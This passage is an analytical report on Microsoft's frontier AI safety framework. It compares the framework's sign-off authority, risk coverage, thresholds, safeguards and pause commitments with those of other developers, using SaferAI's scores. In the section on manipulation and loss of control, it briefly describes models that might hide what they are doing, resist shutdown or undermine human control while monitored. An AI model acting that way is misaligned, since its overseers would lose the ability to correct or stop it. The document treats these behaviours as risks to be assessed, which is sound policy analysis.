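- Companies may not have made it a priority to adapt their governance experience to their frameworks, or to describe it there.
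- Companies may differ in their incentives or capacity to be specific. Those with less capable models, for example, may face less outside pressure to publish a thorough policy.

The idea that frontier AI needs its own practices is hard to reconcile with the way the study scored governance. The criteria are borrowed from older industries and reward conventional arrangements such as risk committees, risk officers and audit departments, so a company with mature governance should find them easier to meet than a start-up would. Anthropic and OpenAI earned points for bodies they created specially for AI, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is essentially a risk officer, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a risk committee that advises management.

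Microsoft's problem looks more like a failure to carry existing practice over into the framework. It scored 0% for escalation procedures, the steps a company takes after an incident, because version 1 contained none. Yet Microsoft already had incident teams and reviews, which it described in its OECD disclosure. The 2026 revision brings some of this into the framework by committing Microsoft to investigate serious incidents, report them to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate", and review its response afterwards. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that the transfer is difficult partly because companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta develop frontier AI alongside many other products, and there is little guidance on how to assign responsibility for it within such companies.

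Microsoft's 90% for describing its governance seems to contradict this explanation, but Stelling and colleagues awarded it mainly for explaining how the framework fits into the company's wider AI programme. OpenAI, G42, Naver and Amazon each scored 75% with sections that describe particular bodies. Microsoft scored 0% on six of the twenty governance criteria, including those for a management risk committee, an advisory committee and a central risk team. Its 90% is difficult to justify because the criterion concerns governance bodies and how they interact, and Microsoft's document gives few details of how the parts of its wider system work.

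Differences in outside pressure explain less. Google DeepMind and Meta are both among the study's five capability leaders and belong to large, established businesses. They scored 12% and 15% for governance, well below Microsoft. G42, which is outside the leading five, scored 38%, more than OpenAI. Lower pressure may still have played a part at Microsoft, which mainly distributed other developers' models when it wrote version 1.

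## Who has the authority to approve a model

Auditors and directors can review a decision, but somebody else has to take it. Under the framework, the power to release a frontier model belongs to the "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, "or their delegates". The test results reach them with a recommendation to deploy the model, and Microsoft requires the recommendation to make a case in three parts:

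- Safeguards have brought the model's risk down to low or medium.
- The marginal benefits of the model outweigh any remaining risk.
- The safeguards and documentation will allow a secure and trustworthy deployment.

All three parts have to hold. On a plain reading, the officers cannot approve a model that is still rated high, even if it would be very useful. Weighing benefit against risk is an additional requirement, which can stop a release that the rating alone would allow.

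The officers must also judge whether the people behind the recommendation made a "good faith attempt" to find the model's full capabilities and reduce the risks. A team that worked honestly with poor methods would pass this check, unless it had deliberately tested the model weakly. The officers therefore have grounds to refuse a careless or evasive recommendation, but no explicit duty to establish that the ratings are correct.

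### What the clause leaves open

Microsoft capitalises "Executive Officers" like a defined term but does not define it. It also leaves out several things that a reader would need in order to know how much protection the sign-off gives:

- It gives no names or job titles for the people who approve models. The one office it does name, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews changes to practices under the framework.
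- It sets no limits on delegation. A delegate could be of any rank, could work on the product in question, and could perhaps pass the task on again.
- It gives nobody else a veto.
- It provides no appeal for an evaluator who thinks the rating or the approval is wrong.
- It offers no method for weighing benefits against risks.

The last omission matters because the second part of the case depends entirely on that weighing. Elsewhere in the framework, "marginal" refers to what a model adds to existing tools. Marginal benefits would presumably be improvements over models people can already use, but Microsoft doesn't say so, or specify whether it means benefits to society, to customers or to Microsoft. Two conscientious officers could therefore follow the clause, read the same file and reach opposite decisions.

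It is unclear whether a model that scores low or medium before Microsoft adds safeguards needs the officers' approval at all. Microsoft also doesn't say who sets the scores or who writes the recommendation, and those people may have more influence over a release than the person who approves it.

The clause also covers only deployment. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it cannot control a risk, but it names nobody with the authority to stop a training run.

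### High marks for having a decision-maker

In SaferAI's assessment of version 1 of the framework, Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft the highest mark of the twelve companies for defining who owns its risks, but no credit on four closely related criteria.

| Criterion | Microsoft | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined owner for every key risk | 75% | 10% | 75% (Microsoft) |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 62.5% | 75% (six companies) |
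| Executive risk officer | 25% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 0% | 90% (G42) |
| Committee that advises management | 0% | 5% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| People who can challenge management | 0% | 10% | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) |
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 0% | 25% | 75% (NVIDIA) |

The pattern makes sense because having a decision-maker is different from being able to hold that person to account or contest the decision. Microsoft says that certain executives decide, and on what basis, which is most of what earns points on the first two criteria. Other people could hold those executives to account only if they knew who the executives were and why they had approved a model. To contest a decision, someone would need the standing to object and force a delay, a second look or a reversal. Microsoft scored zero on the criteria closest to contestability.

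Microsoft's framework does little better on accountability. Microsoft promises to publish evaluations and risk ratings, but not the officers' reasons for approving a model. In its own framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI commits to publishing the reasoning behind deployment decisions for major releases.

The 75% score for risk ownership is hard to defend. The criterion asks for a clearly defined owner for every key risk, and Microsoft assigns no owner to CBRN weapons, cyberoperations or autonomy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in their explanation of the score that Microsoft names nobody more specific than "Executive Officers or delegates". OpenAI received only 10%, although its framework makes "Leadership" responsible for all final decisions, including the acceptance of remaining risk. "Leadership" and "Executive Officers" are about equally vague. A score of 25% for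 Microsoft would be more consistent, and would lower its total by about 0.8 points.

The mark for go/no-go rules is easier to accept. Five other companies received the same score, and ten of the twelve got at least 50%, so it does little to distinguish Microsoft. Microsoft received 25% for having an executive risk officer, based on its Chief Responsible AI Officer. The team thought this post might be equivalent to a risk officer, but found its responsibilities poorly defined. The only duty they quote is reviewing updates.

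Microsoft reasonably gives the final say to executives responsible for AI governance rather than to those responsible for sales or products. In many companies, though, governance executives challenge product teams' plans. If they make the decision themselves, someone else has to challenge them, and Microsoft names nobody to do so.

### Decision bodies at other companies

As at Microsoft, executives make the final decision on approving a model at most of the companies in SaferAI's study. The better-scoring companies differ in the measures they put around that decision.

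OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on the planned safeguards. It assesses the level of capability and the remaining risk, then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders. Its power is limited because the leaders can decide without it, and Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI only 50% for challenging management. Even so, the policy gives a particular group the job of forming a separate view.

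Under the Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. Before deployment, Anthropic sent the decision and the underlying safeguards report to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic had no standing advisory committee, and the study found it unclear whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them. Anthropic has since replaced this policy.

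G42's Frontier AI Governance Board has four members: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs a product. The company promises to give the board internal reports on capability evaluations at least every six months. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for its risk committee but 0% for risk ownership, almost the reverse of Microsoft's result.

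Microsoft's framework has not named any internal governance councils, and Google DeepMind has moved towards similar wording. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three such councils. The third version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", and the study lowered the company's score for advice and challenge.

### A delegate with a launch date

A hypothetical case shows how the missing limits could matter. Suppose evaluators rate a new Microsoft model high for cyberoperations. After the development team adds refusals and monitoring, the evaluators retest the model and rate it medium, but they note that they had only two weeks to try to bypass the safeguards and that a longer test might change the result.

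The officers have delegated approval to a vice-president who runs the division that will sell the model. She has promised customers the model by the end of the month.

The rating is medium, which satisfies the first part of the case. For the second, she has to compare the model's benefits with the remaining risk, and she knows the benefits very well because her division has spent a year preparing to sell them. The documentation is complete, which helps with the third. She must also decide whether the evaluators made a good faith attempt to find the model's capabilities. They did in the time available, which was short because of her launch date, and she approves the release.

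Nobody in this example has lied or broken the framework's rules. An evaluator who disagreed could use Microsoft's reporting channels, but Microsoft doesn't say that a report would delay the launch. An auditor who later checked the procedure would find the right documents and an authorised signature.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could have told the company's leaders that two weeks was too short. G42's board would have brought in people from the risk and legal departments. Anthropic's earlier arrangement would have helped less with the conflict of interest, because a chief executive also cares about launch dates, but it would have involved a second officer in the decision. The simplest fix for Microsoft would be a rule that nobody responsible for a model's schedule or revenue may approve it.

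### Whether a large company has to delegate

One argument for delegating approval is that a company of Microsoft's size can't send everything to its most senior executives. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. It also supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about a product, and the system directs them to the relevant requirements. The specialists who handle difficult cases may also understand them better than a company president would.

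This is a good argument for delegating ordinary product reviews, but a much weaker one for frontier models. The first screen is meant to keep the number of such models small, so senior executives could probably find time for them. Microsoft could also limit delegation by naming the offices that may act as delegates and requiring the officers themselves to decide on any model that scored high or critical before safeguards.

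Amazon is more specific about who must be told about a dangerous result. Stelling and colleagues report that its framework sends any evaluation that exceeds a critical threshold to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. The senior vice-president runs the team that built the model, so naming the offices lets outsiders see a conflict of interest but does not remove it.

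### Who decides, according to Microsoft

Microsoft's other publications suggest who the Executive Officers might be. Its Responsible AI Council meets quarterly under Brad Smith, vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, chief technology officer and executive vice-president of AI. The members are corporate vice-presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales. Microsoft says its responsible AI leaders also regularly engage with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which the framework doesn't mention.

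Smith and Scott could plausibly be the officers in the sign-off clause, but Microsoft does not identify them as such. If Scott is one of them, an executive with a senior role in Microsoft's AI work also helps approve its most dangerous models, and that overlap between roles would extend to the top of the company.

SaferAI also gave Microsoft 0% for having a management risk committee. The Council could not count toward that score because the framework doesn't mention it. If Microsoft added the Council to the framework and received 50%, its total would rise by about 0.8 points. Full marks would be too generous, because Microsoft describes the Council as overseeing the company's general progress on responsible AI and does not say that the Council decides on individual models.

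At lower levels, the structure is closer to the hypothetical. In its April 2025 disclosure to the OECD scheme, Microsoft calls the vice-presidents on the Council "accountable executives" who oversee how well their own groups follow its AI policies. It is useful to have a senior person answer for each group, but that person also has an interest in the group's products. Microsoft doesn't say whether these vice-presidents can act as delegates under the framework.

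The release of MAI-Thinking-1 was a good opportunity to show who approves a model. Microsoft's case study says the development teams identified harmful content, risks from autonomous action and cyber misuse as the main concerns. Microsoft first gave the model to selected customers, then tested it more broadly before the public preview. The case study does not identify who approved either step.

Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's October 2023 account of a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later deployed in other products. The sign-off clause, which Microsoft published sixteen months later, does not mention that board or any successor.

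### The clause in the 2026 revision

Microsoft left the wording of the sign-off clause unchanged in the 2026 revision but added a rule about independence to the section on testing. Internal experts "who are independent from the model development team" now decide whether to involve outside experts. Microsoft could add one sentence to apply the same condition to the people who approve a release. It may already apply that condition in practice, but outsiders can't tell.

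The revision did more to improve the framework's coverage of incidents. SaferAI's 0% for escalation was slightly harsh even for version 1, because Microsoft offered channels for reporting serious incidents and promised to act on them "as appropriate". Version 1 should have scored 10%, and the revision should score higher because it covers incidents more fully. According to its latest transparency report, Microsoft also drew up formal response plans for thirteen types of AI incident in 2025.

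Other companies had gone further in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans, and Anthropic committed to developing procedures for pausing training and restricting access to a model. Microsoft still doesn't say how quickly a serious report must reach senior executives, or who can withdraw a model after release. The decision to withdraw a model could fall to the person who approved it, who would then have to admit that the approval was a mistake.

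## Which dangers the framework covers

Executives who approve a model can weigh only the dangers that someone has looked for. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 7% for risk identification because of the dangers it chose to cover. This was its worst result in their assessment, and it tied for last. The table shows how each criterion contributed to the score.

| Criterion | Share of the dimension | Microsoft | Median | Highest score |
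|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the known risks | 20% | 25% | 25% | 75% (OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Justifying exclusions | 20% | 0% | 10% | 50% (OpenAI) |
| Searching for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% (Amazon) |
| Publishing risk models | 16% | 0% | 17.5% | 50% (Meta, xAI) |
| Defining a method for risk modelling | 11.2% | 0% | 0% | 50% (Meta) |
| Outside validation of risk models | 8% | 10% | 17.5% | 50% (Anthropic, G42, xAI) |
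| Ranking risks by severity and likelihood | 2.4% | 50% | 17.5% | 75% (Cohere) |
| Feeding test findings back into risk models | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 10% (NVIDIA) |

Five of the seven points come from the three dangers that version 1 covers. Microsoft's best mark, 50% for ranking risks, added only 1.2 points because the criterion carries little weight. Stelling and colleagues gave this mark because Microsoft says it keeps assessing how severe and how likely various risks are, and brings the highest-priority ones into the framework. Microsoft doesn't publish the ranking, so outsiders can't see where any particular danger ranks. The remaining 0.8 points are for the advice Microsoft took from outside experts when drawing up its list of dangers.

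### Manipulation and loss of control

Stelling and colleagues expect a framework for chatbot models to cover cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Version 1 covers cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and its third tracked capability, advanced autonomy, overlaps with loss of control but isn't the same. Microsoft rates autonomy mainly by how much skilled work a model can do alone, and a model that can work alone for several days might still stop when told to. Testing only for autonomy wouldn't show whether a model would hide what it was doing or resist being shut down.

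Microsoft's list was typical of the field. In METR's December 2025 comparison of the twelve policies, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA covered manipulation. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI covered loss of control or misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Amazon tracked almost the same three dangers as Microsoft and also scored 25% for coverage.

Microsoft scored 0% on this criterion because its framework leaves out manipulation and loss of control without explaining why. Seven companies scored above zero, some for doing very little. Cohere, which scored 10%, explicitly excludes radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because it considers research into them methodologically immature. Readers may find this reason weak, but they can dispute it because Cohere states it.

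### Microsoft's reason for a short list

Version 1 gives a general reason for excluding some risks, saying that Microsoft focuses on the short to medium term and leaves "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" to research. Stelling and colleagues quote this passage when they discuss measures against loss of control, but report finding nothing relevant about exclusions. A score of 10% would have been more consistent, since Meta received 10% for publishing criteria for including risks without explaining why the excluded risks don't meet them.

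This reason is a weak explanation for the two omissions, though. Microsoft doesn't say whether it considered manipulation too distant, too speculative or not severe enough. The top level of its autonomy scale is a model that fully automates AI research and development, which in February 2025 was hardly less speculative than a chatbot that misleads people on a large scale. In the 2026 revision, Microsoft kept the passage about the short to medium term but added both dangers. Its view of them may have changed during the year, but it doesn't say so.

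A better argument for leaving out manipulation is that rules about products might do more good than a test of the model alone. Microsoft assigns risks that depend heavily on context to its wider AI governance programme, and in the revision it notes that persuasion risks often come from the way people deploy a model. The same persuasive ability could be harmless in a debating exercise but harmful in a companion app for lonely people. This argument doesn't work for loss of control, which Microsoft defines as an ability of the model.

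### Dangers nobody has listed

SaferAI took its criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which proposes three ways to identify risks: literature review, risk modelling and open-ended red teaming. In open-ended red teaming, testers explore a model without a fixed list of harms, hoping to find one that nobody expected. To score well, a company has to commit to doing this before release and explain who will do it, how much time they will have and what access they will have to the model.

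Microsoft was one of nine companies, out of twelve, that scored 0% here, and none scored more than 10%. The omission still matters, because evaluators in Microsoft's second stage look only for the tracked capabilities. New risks can also arise within a danger already on the list. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a model that can suddenly take in much more text at once. Such a model might learn a dangerous technique from documents a user pastes in, even if the technique never appeared in its training data, and a test of what the model already knew would miss this.

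In version 1, Microsoft promised to revisit its list frequently, but it didn't explain how it would find candidates for it.

### What a published risk model looks like

Only Meta and xAI publish any step-by-step account of how a model could cause harm in their frameworks. xAI breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Meta sets out threat scenarios, and one of its cyber scenarios, as Stelling and colleagues reproduce it, runs roughly as follows:

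- **Outcome:** an AI system breaks into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help.
- **Scenario:** it gets into the network, finds sensitive data, gains higher privileges, moves between machines and copies the data out. It does this very quickly, or for much less than criminals would charge.
- **Ability that makes this possible:** it reliably solves complex hacking exercises at the level of a professional.

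An outside security specialist could check whether Meta tested its models on exercises of that difficulty, and could object that the exercises leave out an important step, such as staying undetected for weeks. She could also ask which step the safeguards would block. If the price of criminal services fell, she could ask whether the scenario still made sense.

She could do none of this with Microsoft's framework. For example, Microsoft screens its models for spatial understanding because it considers it a precursor to dangerous abilities, but it doesn't say which danger requires spatial understanding or at what step, so she couldn't tell whether the benchmark is essential or irrelevant.

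Publishing a detailed account of how to make a weapon could help someone make one, but SaferAI's criterion allows companies to remove dangerous details. Meta's scenario is useful to a critic but not much use to an attacker. Even so, Meta and xAI received only 50%, and no company publishes probabilities for its scenarios.

Microsoft was the only one of the twelve to score 0% for risk models, which is slightly harsh. It mentions "threat models relevant to each tracked capability" when explaining how hard evaluators should try to bring out a model's abilities. Stelling and colleagues also contradict themselves by finding no evidence that Microsoft has a risk model for any danger, but writing that its capability thresholds are "grounded in risk modelling". A bare mention earns 10% on their scale. If Microsoft received 10% each for risk models and its reason for exclusions, its score for risk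 identification would rise from 7% to 10.6%, still well below the median of 16%.

### What the 2026 revision adds

The revision responds to most of these criticisms, at least in words. The table's last column shows the new text's estimated score on SaferAI's scale.

| Criticism of version 1 | What Microsoft added | What is still missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It left out manipulation and loss of control | Both are now tracked capabilities | Risk levels for either | 25% → 50% |
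| It gave no reason for exclusions | Excluded risks don't threaten national security or public safety at scale | Which risks Microsoft considered and rejected | 0% → 10% |
| It had no search for unknown risks | Open-ended red teaming, horizon scanning (looking for early signs of new developments), literature reviews, incident monitoring and talks with experts | Who does this, when and with what resources | 0% → 25% |
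| It published no risk models | Microsoft says it does risk modelling for each tracked capability | The risk models themselves | 0% → 10% |
| It had no method for risk modelling | A list of what the models prioritise, including scenarios, attackers and technical bottlenecks | A systematic technique for finding scenarios | 0% → 25% |
| Outsiders did not validate the risk models | Outside experts inform the models | Outsiders who review the finished models and answer for their opinion | 10% → 25% |

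If the other two scores stayed the same, these estimates would raise Microsoft's risk identification score from 7% to about 25%. That would move Microsoft from joint last to third among the frameworks in the study, even though its framework contains no risk model. Another scorer could easily rate several rows a step higher or lower. Publishing risk models as detailed as Meta's would add another six points.

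The passage on risk modelling is the most informative addition. Microsoft says it uses risk models to identify technical bottlenecks, presumably the steps where an attacker would otherwise get stuck. Evaluators use these bottlenecks in the first screen to rule out some scenarios early, and the most important remaining scenarios guide the closer testing. If Microsoft works this way, its evaluators have a reason for each test they choose. But outsiders can't check this, because Microsoft gives no example of a scenario, an attacker or a bottleneck, and doesn't promise to publish any.

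The procedure also has gaps for the two new dangers. Microsoft still screens for the same six general abilities as in version 1. Planning and tool use are plausibly relevant to loss of control, but none of the six measures persuasion. A model that was unusually good at manipulating people but otherwise unremarkable could pass the screen and never reach the closer test. If it did reach that test, evaluators would have no published levels to rate it against. A high or critical rating obliges Microsoft to add safeguards before release, so neither new danger can yet trigger that obligation.

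Microsoft now describes more ways of finding new dangers, but it has removed its promise to revisit the list of tracked capabilities frequently. The nearest replacement is a discussion of the whole framework at least every twelve months.

The new rule for exclusions can conflict with the old one. The new rule leaves out risks that don't threaten national security or public safety at scale. The old rule, which Microsoft kept from version 1, leaves speculative capabilities to research. A danger that was both speculative and potentially catastrophic would therefore belong in the framework under the new rule but not under the old one.

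### Critics or regulators

The EU Code of Practice is a better explanation for these changes than criticism of Microsoft. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code came out in July 2025, seven months before Microsoft's revision. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft already tracked the first two, and it added the others under the names used in the Code.

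The other additions match as well. Under the chapter, companies do open-ended testing of models, develop scenarios, model each risk and estimate its probability and severity. The European Commission suggests drawing information from literature reviews, incident data, forecasts of general trends and expert interviews, and Microsoft's new list of methods is very similar. Microsoft has signed the Code, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), and cites it in its change log.

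Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the Code, so a company that followed the Code would answer many of their criticisms without having read them. The best evidence on whether Microsoft was following the Code or its critics is its risk modelling, where the two differ. SaferAI wants companies to publish their risk models, whereas the Code's measure on risk modelling requires companies to do the modelling but doesn't mention publication. Microsoft now says it does the modelling, but it hasn't published the results. Critics may still have had some influence, since Microsoft credits outside feedback in its 2026 transparency report without saying whose.

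The revision also falls short of the Code on one point. The European Commission expects companies to define measurable levels for each of the four risks and allows other criteria only for risks outside the four. Microsoft has published no such levels for loss of control or manipulation. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy of each signatory's framework, which could contain more than the public version.

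Other companies also find this difficult. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the signatories' taskforce was still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios when it met in March 2026. But a company can publish a provisional answer, as Google DeepMind has done. The Future of Life Institute credits it with adding manipulation and misalignment to its framework, and Stelling and colleagues quote the levels it set. One describes a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and another describes a model that could undermine human control even while people monitor its reasoning. Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory and the misalignment levels illustrative, so it can still revise them, but outsiders already have definitions to criticise.

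## Thresholds, safeguards and the promise to pause

Microsoft publishes risk levels for CBRN weapons, cyberoperations and advanced autonomy, and its safeguards and promise to pause depend on them. Stelling and colleagues scored each step from threshold to pause separately, and their scores for version 1 are uneven.

| What a company should set out | Microsoft's score | Main reason for the lost marks |
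|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds in words | 25% | "Meaningful" and "significantly" have no definition |
| Capability thresholds in numbers | 10% | No published tests or cut-off scores |
| How strong security must be | 50% | Little detail on the attackers it should stop |
| How strong safeguards against misuse must be | 10% | Only a call for "further review and mitigations" |
| Security measures | 75% | Examples instead of fixed requirements |
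| Proof that the security is enough | 10% | Mock attacks, but no argument made in advance |
| Safeguards against misuse | 25% | One list for every danger and risk level |
| Proof that those safeguards are enough | 25% | A second test, with little detail |
| A policy on pausing | 25% | No clear point at which to pause |

### How much help is "meaningful"

Whether a model needs extra safeguards against CBRN misuse depends largely on the phrase "meaningful uplift". If a model gives an expert "some assistance" with a known threat, the rating is medium and Microsoft may release it under its general AI rules. If it gives a less skilled person a "meaningful uplift", the rating is high. Microsoft doesn't say how much help is meaningful or how an evaluator would measure it.

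Suppose evaluators ask two groups of science graduates to plan the production of a harmless stand-in for a known chemical agent. In the group with only a search engine, 20% produce a workable plan, compared with 30% in the group that also has the model. The success rate is one and a half times as high with the model, but most people who have it still fail. One evaluator could call this a meaningful uplift and another could call it slight, and both judgments would be consistent with the framework.

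The second evaluator would then struggle to choose a rating, because slight help to a science graduate fits none of the four levels. The medium level describes help to experts only. In cyberoperations, the levels overlap, so a model that helps a novice find and exploit unknown flaws in critical systems meets the descriptions of both high and critical.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) is slightly more precise. The Forum, an industry body to which Microsoft belongs, looks for help that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled person would need to create a biological threat. It doesn't define "meaningfully", but evaluators can measure time and cost. The Forum also warns that information may not be enough without a laboratory and dangerous materials, so a good score on a written test doesn't prove that a model could help anyone build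 a weapon.

That warning gives some support to Microsoft's argument that thresholds should be defined in words because they need to be flexible while the science is young. A fixed score could mislead if the test was easier than the real task, or if its questions appeared in the training data.

Stelling and colleagues reply that numerical thresholds can be flexible. They want Microsoft to publish the tests and cut-offs it uses now and replace them when better ones appear. Until then, they argue, a cautious number may be less arbitrary than a verbal description. Microsoft took this approach with the compute threshold in version 1 of the framework, which it acknowledged was imperfect and planned to revisit. It could treat test scores the same way. OpenAI already uses a number in one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement, which is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of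 the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

The 25% for Microsoft's wording still looks low. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta received 50% for having several levels that trigger different responses, and Microsoft has four. OpenAI's biological threshold, as METR quotes it, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. This is hardly more exact than Microsoft's phrase, although OpenAI specifies a comparison with the tools available in 2021. Raising Microsoft's score to 50% would add about half a point to its total.

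The explanation for the 25% is also unreliable because it includes the claim that Microsoft's thresholds are grounded in risk modelling, which Stelling and colleagues contradict again when they score the pairing of thresholds with safeguards. The study also contains an arithmetic error. Under its own weights, Microsoft's scores for thresholds stated in words, thresholds stated in numbers and monitoring of outside risks combine to 17%, not the 22% printed. Correcting this would lower Microsoft's overall score by about 0.3 points.

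In the 2026 revision, Microsoft kept its argument for flexibility and didn't use its new risk modelling to explain what "meaningful" means. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it would be hard to show that Microsoft had misapplied a term it never defined.

### Security is the firmest part

A thief who copied a model's weights could train away its refusals and run it where Microsoft couldn't monitor it. The other safeguards therefore depend on security, which is the safeguard Microsoft describes best. Microsoft scored 49% for security measures, above the 40% that Anthropic and OpenAI each received but well below Amazon's 74%.

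Amazon describes its security over nearly three pages, names the encryption standards it uses, and uses formal methods to prove mathematically that some of its measures behave as specified. Microsoft also lists published standards, but it presents its specific measures as examples. It relies on mock attacks to find weaknesses, and a defence that survives them could still fail against a better attacker.

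Two gaps are more serious than the missing detail. Microsoft raises security according to a model's rating, so a model has only baseline protection until evaluators have rated it, and a theft of its weights before then can't be undone. The security that Microsoft promises for critical models also doesn't fully exist yet.

The 2026 revision adds that Microsoft uses the security levels of RAND, an American research organisation, as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights. These levels rank security by how strong an attacker it could resist. Google DeepMind scored well for assigning a RAND level to each of its capability thresholds. Microsoft doesn't say which level applies to each rating, so outsiders still can't tell what standard a high-risk model has to meet.

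Written security plans also deserve some suspicion across the industry. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments, which found that they had done worst on securing model weights.

### One list of safeguards against misuse

Microsoft doesn't say which misuse safeguards each rating requires, except that refusals should cover harmful information at the high or critical level. Its tables of risk levels list the same requirement for both high and critical models: "Further review and mitigations required."

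Different dangers call for different measures, however. A model can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, because few people have a good reason to ask. Refusing to look for flaws in software would also turn away the people who repair it, so checking who the user is may make more sense for cyberoperations. For a model that can work alone for days, the useful limits are on its tools and permissions.

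Treating high and critical models alike is hardest to defend for autonomy. A critical model could fully automate AI research, and its developer could use it internally without ever releasing it. Microsoft requires the extra safeguards "prior to deployment", but OpenAI requires safeguards for critical models during development, whether or not it plans to release them.

Microsoft does set a general standard, though, by requiring a model to score low or medium in the re-test. Stelling and colleagues seem to have undervalued this. They gave Microsoft 10% for stating how strong its safeguards against misuse must be, the same score as Meta, which says only that it reduces risk to "moderate" levels. Microsoft describes its medium level in a few lines for each danger, so 25% would be fairer. The change would add only about 0.1 points to Microsoft's total.

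The quality of the second test matters more than the score. Microsoft doesn't say how hard evaluators must try to get around the safeguards, or how often an attempt may succeed. If one attempt in a hundred produces dangerous instructions, a determined person can keep trying. No company in SaferAI's study commits to a measurable limit of this kind. Microsoft also uses the term "safety buffer" in this passage's heading but never describes one. It may mean the distance between medium and high, which gives little margin if nobody can say where high begins.

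The 2026 revision doesn't change the standard or the shared requirement for high and critical models, but it removes one example of a safeguard that was in version 1, automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Of the safeguards listed, this was the best suited to a model working unsupervised. Microsoft doesn't explain why it removed the example.

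### What Microsoft promises to pause

Microsoft promises in one sentence that if it identifies a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it "will pause development and deployment" until its methods can address the risk. The wording is "will" rather than "may", and there is no exception that lets Microsoft continue if its competitors do. In December 2025, METR listed Microsoft among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Only six of the twelve policies had both.

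The weakness in the promise to pause is the vague word "sufficiently". Stelling and colleagues recognised a clear commitment but gave it 25%, because Microsoft doesn't link the pause to a defined level of protection or describe how it would carry out a pause. The re-test partly clarifies the word, since a model that still scores high after every available safeguard has presumably not been sufficiently mitigated. But Microsoft doesn't say how many rounds of safeguards it may try first, whether training continues in the meantime, or whether pausing deployment means withdrawing a model that customers already use.

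Some of this vagueness affects the whole field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards a capability requires. They can still state what they are trying to prevent. xAI, for example, refers to more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Microsoft refers to threats to national security and "at-scale" risks to public safety, without giving its executives a comparable figure to work from.

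Microsoft's 25% for its policy on pausing is nevertheless hard to reconcile with xAI's 50%. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". That wording is no clearer than Microsoft's "sufficiently", and the promise is weaker. Stelling and colleagues call xAI's promise heavily hedged, and their method is supposed to mark down discretionary wording. Meta also received 50%, although its promise applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Giving Microsoft 50% would add about 0.8 points to its total.

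Microsoft repeated the sentence unchanged in February 2026, the same month Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. On paper, Microsoft's commitment on that point is now firmer than Anthropic's, but competitors can still affect it through the way Microsoft rates its models.

### Measuring a model against what rivals have released

Under the framework's marginal uplift clause, a model's rating depends partly on what is already available. If a rival has released a model that can guide a novice through a cyberattack, a new Microsoft model with the same ability adds little risk, so evaluators could rate it lower than they would have before the rival's release. If they rate it medium, Microsoft has no duty to add the extra safeguards and no reason to pause.

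Stelling and colleagues object that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. If every company measures itself against the others, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a related problem, "risk creep", in its technical report on thresholds. Each new model may add too little risk to count as dangerous, but the additions accumulate. If each of ten successive models cuts the remaining work needed for an attack by a tenth, together they remove about 65% of the original work, even though none looks alarming next to its predecessor.

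The Forum also gives reasons for comparing a model with those already available. A company that held to a fixed baseline could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The argument is strongest when the rival's model has open weights, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it, and withholding an equivalent model takes nothing away from an attacker. It is weaker when the rival's model is available only through a monitored service, because its owner can still add safeguards or withdraw it.

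Comparison with rivals is common, but some companies put more conditions on it:

- OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep stronger safeguards than the rival.
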